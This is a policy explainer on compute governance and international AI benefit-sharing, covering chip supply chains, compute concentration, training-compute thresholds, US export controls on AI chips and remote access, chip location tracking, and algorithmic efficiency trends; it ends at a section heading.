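# Compute Governance and AI Benefit-Sharing: What Diplomats Are Told and What States Are Negotiating

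## What are compute governance and benefit-sharing, and why are diplomats briefed on them?

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware and services to carry out AI policy. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. A government practises compute governance when it restricts exports of AI chips, requires companies to report very large training runs, or pays for scientists to use a public machine. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as work that helps people in more countries gain from AI, economically or in other ways, and gain from it sooner. This can mean sending chips or data abroad, opening up access to finished AI systems, or sharing some of the money those systems earn.

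Diplomats learn about the two subjects together because both concern the same scarce hardware. A few governments can use it to influence AI, and most others have very little of it.

### Chips, FLOP and data centres

An AI system has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data and algorithms are hard to control because people can easily copy and share them, whereas computing hardware is physical and someone has to manufacture and deliver it. The relevant hardware is the AI chip, a processor specialised for the calculations that AI models need. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Researchers began training AI systems on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and the systems have grown with the hardware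 since.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP, which measures the size of a training run, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus, owned by the American company xAI, as the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. Its theoretical top speed was about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A day (86,400 seconds) at that speed comes to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum. Lawmakers use total FLOP to set compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

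Colossus reached that speed by linking 200,000 AI chips into a single cluster. Clusters sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and networking. The chips and other hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, and the machine drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that had under 28,000 chips, drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading machines doubled every nine months between Summit and Colossus, while their cost and power needs doubled about every year. Companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40 to 80 per cent over the same period. In *AI Supercomputers*, the public database that accompanies the paper, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that Colossus could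 repeat the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in under two hours, compared with two weeks for the original run.

Training builds a model from data and uses more compute than any other part of development. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, often with many copies at once. The difference matters to a foreign ministry because a country that wants to build its own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, needs a huge cluster for training, while one that wants its clinics or tax office to use AI needs inference, which it can run on far fewer chips or rent from abroad. The line has blurred somewhat, since developers now also get better answers by using more compute during inference. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel of 40 researchers who assess the evidence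 on AI for governments, lists this among the drivers of recent progress.

### From the chip-making machine to the cloud

A few companies supply most of the world's AI chips and the services that run on them. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. NVIDIA, in the United States, designs AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, and cloud companies rent out time on them over the internet. AI developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. The Panel reported in the United Nations document that one supplier holds 80 per cent or more of the world market in lithography (ASML), in leading-edge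 manufacture (TSMC) and in chip design (NVIDIA). In memory, cloud services and access to models by API, the three largest suppliers together hold over 60 per cent.

The figure for NVIDIA probably overstates its share of the world's AI chips, because it hardly counts those that Google designs and mostly keeps for its own data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the industry, estimates that Google's chips are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a standard unit. It also estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Google's chips would then make up nearly a fifth of the total. AMD, Amazon and Huawei account for some of the rest, so NVIDIA's share is probably below 80 per cent. This makes little difference to most governments, because three of those four rivals are American and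 the other is Chinese.

### Where the computing power is

The concentration figure that diplomats hear most often also comes from the Panel. In 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent, and the rest of the world 10 per cent. The Panel also reported that 59 notable AI models came from institutions in the United States that year, 35 from China, and 13 from everywhere else.

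The shares of computing power that the Panel cites come from Pilz and colleagues. They searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers, and kept any system that, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading one. The country shares are based on 470 such systems. The list includes only systems the researchers could find, so it is looser than a ranking of the world's top 500, and they estimate that it captures only 10 to 20 per cent of all the capacity that fits their definition.

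Coverage is also uneven. The list includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government machines better than corporate ones because governments publish more. China's share in the data rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022 before falling to 15, and the researchers are unsure whether the peak was real or resulted from sparse data. They think the overall split between countries is sound because they could check it against other sources. They found the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Missing machines would have to be numerous and heavily concentrated outside the United States to overturn that ranking, but China's 15 per cent share is much less certain.

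The data also stop in March 2025, 16 months before the Panel published in July 2026. If the leading machines kept doubling in speed every nine months, they became more than three times as fast in that time. The minimum size for inclusion matters too, especially for poorer countries. By March 2025, a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of Colossus's chips to make the list. A university cluster of 200 chips could transform research in a country that has none, but it would be too small to be included.

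Most importantly, a count by location leaves out who owns the machines and who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, wherever the hardware was located. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. A state can therefore host a large data centre owned by a foreign company and used by customers on another continent. The host state has legal authority over the building, but the owner answers to a different government, and a third government may decide whether more chips can be exported to it. It is also common for a country with no cluster of its own to rent computing power through the cloud, which it can do for as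 long as it can pay and the provider is willing.

### How control and access meet

Compute governance includes more than restriction. Sastry and colleagues report that by early 2024 governments were already investing in domestic compute production, controlling exports to rivals, and subsidising access for people outside the big technology companies. They argue that hardware is a useful means of governing AI because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and because few firms make it. They describe policies that would use hardware to see what developers are doing, enforce rules, or change who gets computing power. The last group includes moving AI development towards countries that have little of it, which is close to benefit-sharing.

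Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing, not all of them charitable. Some advocates want economic growth and development in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, so that they can shape AI and depend less on foreign suppliers. The third motive is geopolitical, since a leading AI state may share technology to win partners, open markets, or bring other countries into agreements on safety. The UN's earlier advisory body on AI argued for benefit-sharing on grounds of development and self-determination, while officials of the Trump administration have spoken of promoting American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. These motives can conflict, because a supplier gains influence if it can switch off a country's access, which takes away some of the independence the country may have wanted from the technology.

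Suppose a state with no AI cluster wants to import 2,000 AI chips. Its development ministry sees the shipment as the start of a national research programme. Officials in the exporting country have to consider whether someone will resell the chips, or rent them to a military that could not buy them directly. They can refuse a licence, or grant one and ask for reports on where the chips are and what they run. Dennis and colleagues observe that export controls at present mostly limit the spread of advanced chips. But a supplier that can withhold chips could also use them to bargain, for example by offering hardware in return for commitments on security. The field calls this conditional access. Such a bargain might not be fair. In the United Nations document, the Panel warned that the ability to withdraw compute gives suppliers coercive power. It suggested that better global access would weaken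 that power and open new markets for suppliers.

Costa Rica has a stake on both sides. The country has nothing on the scale of Colossus. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session on AI safety in Geneva on 7 July 2026, its representative, who was co-chairing, repeated the 75 and 15 per cent figures. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks get measured, which languages testers cover and which institutions count as competent to certify a system as safe. She asked for shared terms, comparable incident reports and multilingual testing before governments meet again in 2027. Less than two weeks earlier, Costa Rica had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer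 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the initiative plans a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals and record their provenance, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform could bring importers quicker deliveries and give exporters a better idea of where their chips end up. Membership does not in itself bring Costa Rica any chips, and the initiative's declaration is not binding.

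### The UN bodies, and the people who have to follow them

The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. In this agreement on digital cooperation, it committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and it set up both in 2025 through resolution 79/325.

Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

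At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session its present mandate provides for.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. In July 2026 it also helped launch a commission whose members include heads of state and executives from companies such as NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft.

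The WSIS Forum, named after the World Summit on the Information Society, is a meeting of governments and other groups on digital development. The ITU organises it with three other UN bodies. It met in Geneva in the same week as the Dialogue.

In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner and colleagues report. Both priorities soon raise questions about compute, and many delegations have little help with them. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and it adds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. In a small permanent mission, a state's diplomatic office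 at the UN, one person may follow all of these meetings alongside trade or disarmament. Outside organisations such as the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, therefore brief diplomats on what a FLOP is, who controls the chips and what a country without them might reasonably ask for.

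## How can governments use computing power to govern AI?

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to use computing hardware to govern AI: seeing who develops what, deciding who gets compute, and enforcing rules. They argue that these uses are possible because hardware can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Nineteen people wrote the paper, including several OpenAI staff. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers for this reason. They also admit that many of the proposed mechanisms have had only a cursory investigation.

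### Why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Large clusters are detectable because they need so much space and electricity, whereas an algorithm fits on a laptop. The servers that Sastry and colleagues use as an example each hold eight H100 chips and draw about 10 kilowatts, so 16,000 chips need about 20 megawatts, excluding cooling. That would supply roughly 17,000 households. The owner has to obtain a site, permits and a grid connection, and the building is usually visible in satellite images. But the images show only the building, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers rather than AI clusters, so a government has to ask the operator what the machines are doing.

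Computing power is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it or refuse to rent it out, and while one user has it, nobody else can use that time. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm or dataset, because deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A trained model is just as hard to withdraw once its developer has released it or someone has stolen it.

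Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they work, how much memory they have and how quickly they exchange data. Research talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary from field to field.

Finally, only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a rule that binds those companies affects nearly every advanced chip in the world. New suppliers cannot easily replace them, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But only a few governments can use the supply chain in this way. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan have legal authority over the companies that are hardest to replace. Most other states have authority only over data centres on their own territory and over companies that sell AI to their residents.

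Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability but "medium" on excludability and quantifiability. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

In most industries, regulators restrict dangerous products and courts hold manufacturers liable. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should also watch how companies develop AI, because a copy of a finished model can run on fairly little hardware and regulators could never find every copy. They add that criminals or hostile states may steal a model that its developer has kept private. Some dangers could also arise inside the company before release. Heim and colleagues accept that penalties after the fact suit many problems with AI, but would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation for them, such as a catastrophe or a serious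 threat to national security. Someone who doubts that frontier AI could cause such harms therefore has much less reason to accept controls on compute.

### Measuring a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the cluster achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

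16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

There is another way to reach an estimate, which requires no information about the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the result from the hardware. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the formula.

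Having both methods is useful because they rely on information held by different parties. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, while the developer knows the size of the model and its training data. If the two estimates differed by a factor of ten, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. Small errors matter less. At 30 per cent utilisation, for example, the total comes to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the two thresholds lawmakers have mostly used.

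The example run uses five times the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and half the higher threshold of 10²⁶. Its cluster would pass the lower threshold after 18 days and reach the higher one after about six months. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks at the same utilisation.

### Seeing who develops what

A compute threshold lets a government identify which companies are carrying out large AI training runs. The developer estimates how much computing power a run requires and notifies the authorities if it meets the threshold set in law. The authorities can then question the company and ask for its safety tests. A state can do this without controlling any chips, provided that it has legal power over the developer or over access to its own market.

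| Law or order | Training compute that triggers it | Does a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP count? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No, unless the data are mainly biological | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
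| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |

If a general-purpose model exceeds the EU figure, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

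President Biden's 2023 executive order went further by covering hardware as well as models. Companies had to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and share the results of safety tests. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster in the example has about a sixth of that capacity, and Colossus has twice the threshold. Sastry and colleagues noted in February 2024 that no publicly known model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, so the order was mainly meant for future systems. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025.

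California now requires developers above its threshold to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. US Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. The proposal, which is not law, would set federal minimum safeguards and generally leave stricter state laws in place, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

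None of the laws in force prohibits a company from training a large model. A compute threshold determines which companies have to answer questions. It is only a rough guide to danger, since some specialised models are remarkably capable with far less compute.

Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies could also help monitor AI development. Banks have to establish who their customers are before handling large sums, and similar "know your customer" rules for compute would require providers to verify the identity of anyone renting a very large cluster, record how much they used, and report use above a set amount to the authorities. Providers already have much of this information because they usually bill by the hour for each chip. They can also often distinguish training from inference without reading the customer's data. As Heim and colleagues explain, a cluster that serves users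 has constant internet traffic, whereas one that trains a model usually reads data stored on site.

Executive Order 14110 included a duty of this kind for foreign customers with training runs above its threshold, but the duty ended when the order was revoked. The customer checks now required by American law come from export controls and mainly establish which country a customer's owners are in.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with records of every frontier training run would become a prime target for espionage, and that staff who left the regulator for a company could take secrets with them. Checking only the largest customers would protect ordinary cloud users but do little to protect the commercial secrets of frontier developers, since theirs are the runs the regulator wants to know about.

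Countries that host data centres can collect information too, even if, like Malaysia, they make no leading AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported.

### Deciding who gets compute

To allocate compute, a government chooses the people or purposes it wants to support, then pays for hardware or cloud credits, invites applications and assigns time on the machines. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all fund public computing for researchers. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could also favour work on public health, clean energy or defences against AI misuse.

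Cloud credits are quicker to arrange because the government does not have to build anything, but they strengthen the largest cloud companies, which are mostly American. Sastry and colleagues observe that the choice is especially difficult for countries other than the United States and China, because relying on foreign providers may leave them more vulnerable.

A more speculative proposal is for a government or an alliance of governments to buy a large reserve of compute, then release or withhold it to influence the pace of AI progress. The reserve would need enough chips to affect the whole market, and whoever managed it would have great power over the industry.

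Governments also allocate compute by denying it to others. The most important example is US export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, banned sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. It also restricted the equipment and software China would need to make such chips itself. The controls covered data-centre chips but exempted consumer products such as gaming chips.

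BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since then. In October 2023 it broadened them to close loopholes and added more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). In December 2024 it added to its foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make using American technology, including chips manufactured entirely outside the United States.

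The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was much broader. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with close allies at the top, and made access to AI chips depend on a country's tier. It would also have controlled exports of some model weights, the trained parameters of a model. Industry and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the confusion that followed. The rule had also written some older guidance into law, and it was unclear how much of that guidance still applied. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the tiers and the controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product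 rule for advanced chips.

Meanwhile the administration relaxed its policy on sales to China, agreeing in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell the H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The department can refuse a licence one year and grant it the next, so an importing country has to follow its decisions as well as the text of the rules.

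### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them from a data centre in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service, and that export controls did not cover it because nothing crossed a border. A rule that took effect on 19 November changed this. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

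A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It applies wherever the data centre is, even if an American company operates it. A data centre that starts to serve these customers with chips it already owns may also need a licence. Operators that were already providing large amounts of compute to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

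BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, a figure The Vanguard USA also gives, citing TechCrunch. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule affects data centres with far less capacity than frontier training requires. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the diffusion rule would have allowed a low-volume order of more than twice that amount without a licence.

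Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, an exporter must find out whether any of the data centre's customers belong to companies from the restricted countries. BIS also expects the exporter to keep records of the data centre's own checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train or supply a model for a restricted one, so the exporter has to look beyond the data centre's direct customers.

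The list of restricted countries matters to diplomats outside the US-China rivalry. It includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company from one of these countries would rarely rent 750 H100s on its own. But its nationality could still make a cautious data centre reluctant to accept it, because refusing a small customer is easier than proving that the rule does not apply.

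Other countries face new requirements on the chips themselves. Before November, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company could. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only approved entities.

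The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clear authority over rented computing power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a new statute, and doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The rule is in force for now, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

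Congress may soon make the controls harder for a president to relax. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the relevant leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described the ban in a revised draft as permanent. The Match Act would have Washington negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose its own controls on foreign manufacturers such as ASML. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure chips against diversion. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills have a good chance of passing, but all three were still proposals at that point.

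### Enforcing the rules

Enforcement requires someone to notice a violation and someone with the power to respond. With compute, the response can be quick. A cloud company can cut off a customer who is running a dangerous system, much as a web host can shut down a site that sells illegal drugs. To enforce export controls, the US government can refuse licences or put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send that company.

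The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, shows that enforcement can be slow because officials must decide to act as well as detect the chips. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling of chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite the *New York Times*, NVIDIA's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department maintains that it followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the company had become the subject of a political scandal.

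Some researchers therefore want to build limits into the hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, while running one copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen. An exporter could in principle sell chips that connect quickly with only a small number of others. A hospital could use these chips to run a model, but a developer could not easily combine them into a training cluster. Such chips did not exist when Heim and colleagues described the idea, and someone would still have to show that buyers could not remove the limit.

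Heim and colleagues also discuss dividing control over a very large training run among several parties, so that it could not start without their digital approval, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. This could improve safety but also concentrate power, because the parties holding the keys could block a competitor's harmless run as well as a dangerous one. They propose exempting small-scale computing, reviewing technical limits regularly and allowing appeals to the courts. These safeguards would protect people inside a functioning legal system better than they would protect a foreign government that depends on the same chips.

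### Checking where a chip is

Export licences specify where a chip may go, but a buyer can later resell or move it. Location verification would help the exporting government detect this. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the sales records, or the company can sign a statement that the chips are still there. Both methods depend on honest records or frequent visits.

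A chip could also help prove its location by answering a message, called a ping, from a server in a known place. The chip replies with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

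Timing a chip's reply to an approved server is a good way to confirm that the chip is nearby, because a cheat can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. It is a worse way to prove that a chip is somewhere forbidden, because a slow network also causes delays and a chip that is switched off does not answer. The method also fails if someone can extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies and use it in another machine.

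American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed its chip-tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

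NVIDIA's later conduct partly supports Foster's account. In the week of a Senate hearing on 3 December, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Eastland reports that the requirement applies to "neocloud" customers, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. No law yet requires the software, and the announcement does not show that it would work against a buyer determined to deceive it.

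The bill's requirements would also depend on feasibility. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The department would choose from options that include pings and periodic audits. If it accepted the industry's doubts about pings, it could settle for audits.

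Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise inspections, so an operator could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is reasonable, but the department could require short-notice visits when it writes the detailed rules. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so mandatory checks might not begin until late 2027 even if Congress passes the defence act in December 2026.

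## How reliable is compute as a policy lever?

Export licences, reporting thresholds and chip tracking are all based on the assumption that a developer needs many advanced chips to build a powerful model. This is still true at the frontier, where compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. But the assumption weakens over time for any particular level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less compute.

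### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. It rises when researchers find better training methods or use better data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would then take only about 1,000 in 2024.

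The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data.

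Old and new AI models are hard to compare because most tests become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale. It estimates a gain of about six times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The results vary widely, with the compute requirement halving in a year at one level and falling 30,000-fold at another. The median annual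 reduction is 16-fold, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

The choice of figure determines how long a threshold keeps its meaning. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The time until it takes 10²⁵ is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (annual gain)

| Annual gain | Basis of the estimate | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
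| 6 times | Ho and colleagues: one scale built from 38 tests | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | MIRI: median across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI: weighted average of the same levels | 7 months |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a developer could match a model that barely met California's threshold about 15 months later, using a training run below the EU's lower threshold.

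All these numbers are uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a newer model may be better prepared for the tests than for real work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models. The author removed them and got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 60. The critic withdrew that objection but still doubted the method, and nonetheless forecast that the compute needed to match one recent Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Tenfold a year is a reasonable planning assumption, but it would be unwise to fix it in a law or treaty.

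Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run, a decade of better algorithms may have cut compute needs only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware. If this pattern holds, hobbyists cannot count on the same savings as large companies. The pattern is less reassuring about developers who can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

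Sastry and colleagues accept that efficiency gains erode control over any fixed capability. They reply that the leading developers apply the same gains to much larger clusters, so the most capable models still come from a few companies that regulators can find. This argument holds if the danger comes from the most capable models at any given time, but not if it begins at a fixed level, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, because a small cluster will eventually be enough to reach that level.

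Regulators can lower a compute threshold as efficiency improves, but each reduction covers more developers of harmless models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute mainly as an initial filter to identify models that need closer examination. A filter can be useful even if it misses a few models, and the annual reviews that Sastry and colleagues recommend could keep it roughly up to date. It will still miss specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes with superhuman accuracy and took less than 10²³ operations to train.

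### More inference, and models that learn from other models

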